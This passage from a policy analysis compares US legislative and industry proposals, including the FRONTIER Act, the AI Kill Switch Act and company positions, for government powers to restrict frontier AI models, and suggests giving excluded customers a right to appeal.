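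The Center for American Progress describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem. It suggests a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It wants these safeguards to apply whichever law officials use, which would close one of the gaps in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has called for equal rules for all frontier developers. It says the process should be "durable, transparent" and give cyber defenders certainty about access, but it has not proposed an appeal for refused customers. According to Just Security, OpenAI published a policy paper on the day of the June order and planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Just Security reads the paper as also implying a network of government-approved partners.

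AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about frontier model risks. The bill could help providers warn each other about dangerous techniques, but it does not cover customer approval.

| Proposal | Models or customers? | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
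| FRONTIER Act | Mainly models, but orders could exclude customers | In House committees at last report |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign customers, through a new licensing power | Passed by the House in January; pending at last report |
| Senate antitrust bill | Information about models | Introduced in July |
| Center for American Progress | Models | Recommendation to Congress |
| Anthropic | Mainly models, with a general call for certainty about access | Some voluntary commitments to the government; no law |
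| OpenAI | Models, with approved partners implied | Company proposal |

With a fairly small change to the FRONTIER Act, Congress could give customers excluded by an order, whether by name or category, the same right as the developer to see the reasons and request an exemption within 14 days. Officials might then receive thousands of requests if they restricted a popular model, which would give them a reason to define the excluded group narrowly.
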